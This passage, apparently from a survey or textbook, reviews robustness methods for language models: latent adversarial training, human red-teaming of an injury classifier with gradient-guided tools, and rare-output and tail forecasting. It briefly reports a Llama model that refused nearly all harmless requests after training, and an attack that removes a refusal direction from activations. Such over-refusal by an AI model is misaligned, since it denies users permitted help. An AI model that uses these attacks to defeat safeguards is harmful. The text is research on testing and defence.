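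In language models, real inputs reach only a tiny fraction of the activation space. If a layer has 4,096 activations per token, a 20-token text produces 81,920 activations at that layer. Even if each could take only two values, there would be more than $10^{24{,}000}$ combinations, compared with about $10^{94}$ possible texts of that length.

A learner trained against impossible states may become needlessly cautious, which may be why the Llama model mentioned earlier refused nearly all harmless requests after latent adversarial training. Training on impossible states may still help, because they may share weaknesses with real ones, and a smaller $\varepsilon$ can reduce the excess caution. But a smaller $\varepsilon$ also excludes more of the real inputs whose activations lie far from those in the training data. The inner search is also still non-convex, so a low loss after training does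 not guarantee robustness.

*Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) found a further drawback of the method in Llama 2 7B. An attacker can make a model stop refusing by removing a particular direction from its activations. After latent adversarial training, this attack worked less well with directions computed from other models, but better with one computed from the trained model itself. The training had changed where the model was weak, which an attacker with access to the weights could exploit.

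### People with better tools

People can try any text and recognise failures that no automatic test would detect, but they are slow. In *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) measured how much a tool and adversarial training changed how quickly people found failures. A language model continued short stories, and a classifier with 304 million parameters had to reject any continuation in which a character was injured. The classifier failed when it accepted such a continuation as safe.

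The team, from the non-profit Redwood Research, trained the classifier in three rounds. Contractors first wrote examples that fooled the classifier, without any aid. GPT-3 then paraphrased these, and the team kept the paraphrases that still fooled the classifier. In the last round, the contractors used a tool that highlighted the words that most influenced the classifier's score. When they clicked on a word, the tool listed plausible replacements, ordered by how far each would lower the score. The tool used the gradient to find words worth changing, and the contractor made sure that the text still described an injury.

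| Average time to find a failure | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Before adversarial training | 20 minutes | 13 minutes |
| After all three rounds | 44 minutes | 26 minutes |

Training roughly doubled the time in both cases. Without the tool, the time rose by a factor of 2.2, with a 95 per cent range of 1.5 to 3.5. Most texts that fooled the final classifier also fooled the earlier ones, so its remaining failures were mainly old ones that training had missed. This is a better result than that of the planted-fault experiment, in which training made a fault harder to find.

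On ordinary stories, the error rate did not improve. The original and final classifiers each accepted 2 of 2,447 injurious texts. With so few errors, the true rate could be anywhere between about 0.01 and 0.3 per cent, so this test would have missed a substantial improvement or decline. The low rate came largely from a strict threshold, at which both classifiers rejected about a quarter of harmless texts. Filtering this strictly did not noticeably reduce the quality of the stories because the generator could try again, but retrying may not suit other tasks.

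The examples contractors found against the final classifier tended to be milder, with injuries implied rather than described. The researchers used the same tool with different strategies and still found examples with direct injuries, so the classifier's apparent improvement was partly due to how the contractors searched. Ziegler and colleagues propose training attackers better and giving them a wider range of tools.

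This approach mainly requires labour. The last round produced about 3,000 injurious texts for training, which took roughly 660 hours at 13 minutes each. Needing 26 minutes to find such a text would do little to deter an attacker.

### Estimating a probability without an example

If a failure occurs once in a billion inputs, ordinary testing will almost certainly miss it. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compares ways to estimate how often a small language model produces a particular token when inputs come from a known distribution.

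Importance sampling draws inputs from a different distribution that makes the rare output more likely, then corrects for the bias. Suppose the inputs that trigger this output normally have a probability of one in a million, and the new distribution raises it to one in ten. Each success then counts as 1/100,000. A thousand draws give about 100 successes and an estimate of $100\times10^{-5}/1{,}000$, which is one in a million. The method still depends on a search, because it requires finding a distribution that favours those inputs.

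Activation-based methods don't need an input that triggers the rare output. One method splits the model's final activations into two parts, treats the parts as independent and pairs every first part with every second. A thousand real inputs yield a million artificial combinations, some of which may produce the rare output even if none of the real inputs did. The resulting estimate can be wrong if the parts aren't independent. Suppose the output appears only when both parts are unusually high, and each is high for 1 per cent of inputs. The method would estimate the output's probability at one in 10,000, but the true probability is zero if the two parts are never high together.

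Importance sampling had the lowest error in tests on two small transformers, averaged over eight kinds of text. The two importance samplers scored between 2.2 and 3.3, while the best activation-based method scored 3.8 on one model and 4.9 on the other. Giving the same estimate for every output scored 6.5 and 6.9. Activation-based methods might still work when nobody can find a trigger, but these tests don't establish that they do.

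*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) found that, for the rarest outputs, importance sampling often finds no triggering input and returns zero, while the activation-based approach tends to overestimate. A false zero is the more dangerous error for a designer who relies on the estimate. The paper proposes reaching the rare event in stages, each defined by a higher score than the last. If a tenth of the inputs that reach each stage pass it, nine stages give a probability of one in a billion, and each stage needs only a modest number of samples. This should work best when the score rises gradually towards the failure, but a trigger that works like a password has no intermediate stages.

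### Forecasting from the worst queries so far

Most language models choose their words at random from a distribution, so every query has some chance of producing an answer that shows the unwanted behaviour. Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use this elicitation probability, which ordinary tests discard. Testers can measure it even when it is far too small for the behaviour to appear in a sampled answer. They can then use the largest values in a test to predict what will happen with many more queries.

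The forecast converts each elicitation probability $p$ into a score, $-\ln(-\ln p)$, and assumes that, at the high end, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls linearly with that score. Suppose a designer tests 1,000 queries, and the tenth-highest $p$ is $10^{-6}$ and the highest is $10^{-4}$. From the worst 1 in 100 to the worst 1 in 1,000, the size of the exponent falls from 6 to 4, which divides it by 1.5. Under the linear assumption, each further tenfold increase in rarity divides it by 1.5 again.

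| Worst query among | Exponent | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 2.67 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1.78 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | 1.19 | 6.5% |

If the designer had only sampled one answer to each of the 1,000 queries, the chance of seeing the behaviour would have been below 0.2 per cent. Yet the forecast predicts a query that elicits it about once in 15 attempts.

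Jones and colleagues report that such forecasts predicted the share of dangerous queries well across all their settings, even for levels of risk that did not appear in the test. A rival method based on the log-normal distribution moderately underestimated the extremes, which led it to severely underestimate how often they occur. Extrapolation from a few points is therefore very sensitive to the assumed shape of the tail. It also requires that later queries come from the same distribution as the test queries.

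### An opponent who chooses the input

Both the estimates and the forecasts describe inputs drawn at random, whereas the min-max problem concerns the worst input. Suppose one query in a billion always makes a model fail and no others do. The average failure probability is then $10^{-9}$, and a million random queries have a 0.1 per cent chance of including a failure. The maximum failure probability is 1, because an opponent who knows a failing query succeeds every time.

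An average does limit an opponent who can't depart far from ordinary inputs. Let $P(x)$ be the usual probability of an input, $q(x)$ its probability under the opponent and $p(x)$ the chance of failure. If the opponent makes no input more than $K$ times as likely as usual, then

$$\sum_x q(x)\,p(x)\ \le\ K\sum_x P(x)\,p(x).$$

If the average failure rate is one in a billion and $K=1{,}000$, the opponent succeeds at most once in a million attempts. But if the opponent always sends one text that ordinary users would write with probability $10^{-40}$, $K$ is $10^{40}$ and the limit is useless.

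A low average failure rate is still worth having, because most users aren't trying to make the model fail. But even with only such users, a failure rate of one in a billion gives a 63 per cent chance of at least one failure in a billion independent queries.

The guarantees, opponents and model sizes differ as follows:

| Substitute | What it guarantees | Against whom | Model size tried |
|---|---|---|---|
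| Certified training, then an exact check | No allowed change causes an error on the certified images | Anyone who stays within the pixel budget | Seven-layer convolutional networks |
| Randomised smoothing | No error within the stated radius, with up to a 0.1% chance that a certificate is wrong | Anyone who stays within the radius | A 552-million-parameter denoiser with a 305-million-parameter classifier |
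| Networks with a limited slope | No error within the stated radius | Anyone who stays within the radius | 2 billion parameters |
| Latent adversarial training | Nothing proven | Tested against backdoors and jailbreaks | 8 billion parameters |
| Human search with tools | Nothing beyond the failures found | Tested against contractors and researchers | 304 million parameters |
| Rare-output estimation | An estimate with no proven limit on its error | Random inputs from a known distribution | Small transformers, including one with two layers |
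| Forecasting from the worst queries | A forecast that holds if the tail keeps its shape | Users whose queries resemble the test queries | Large language models |
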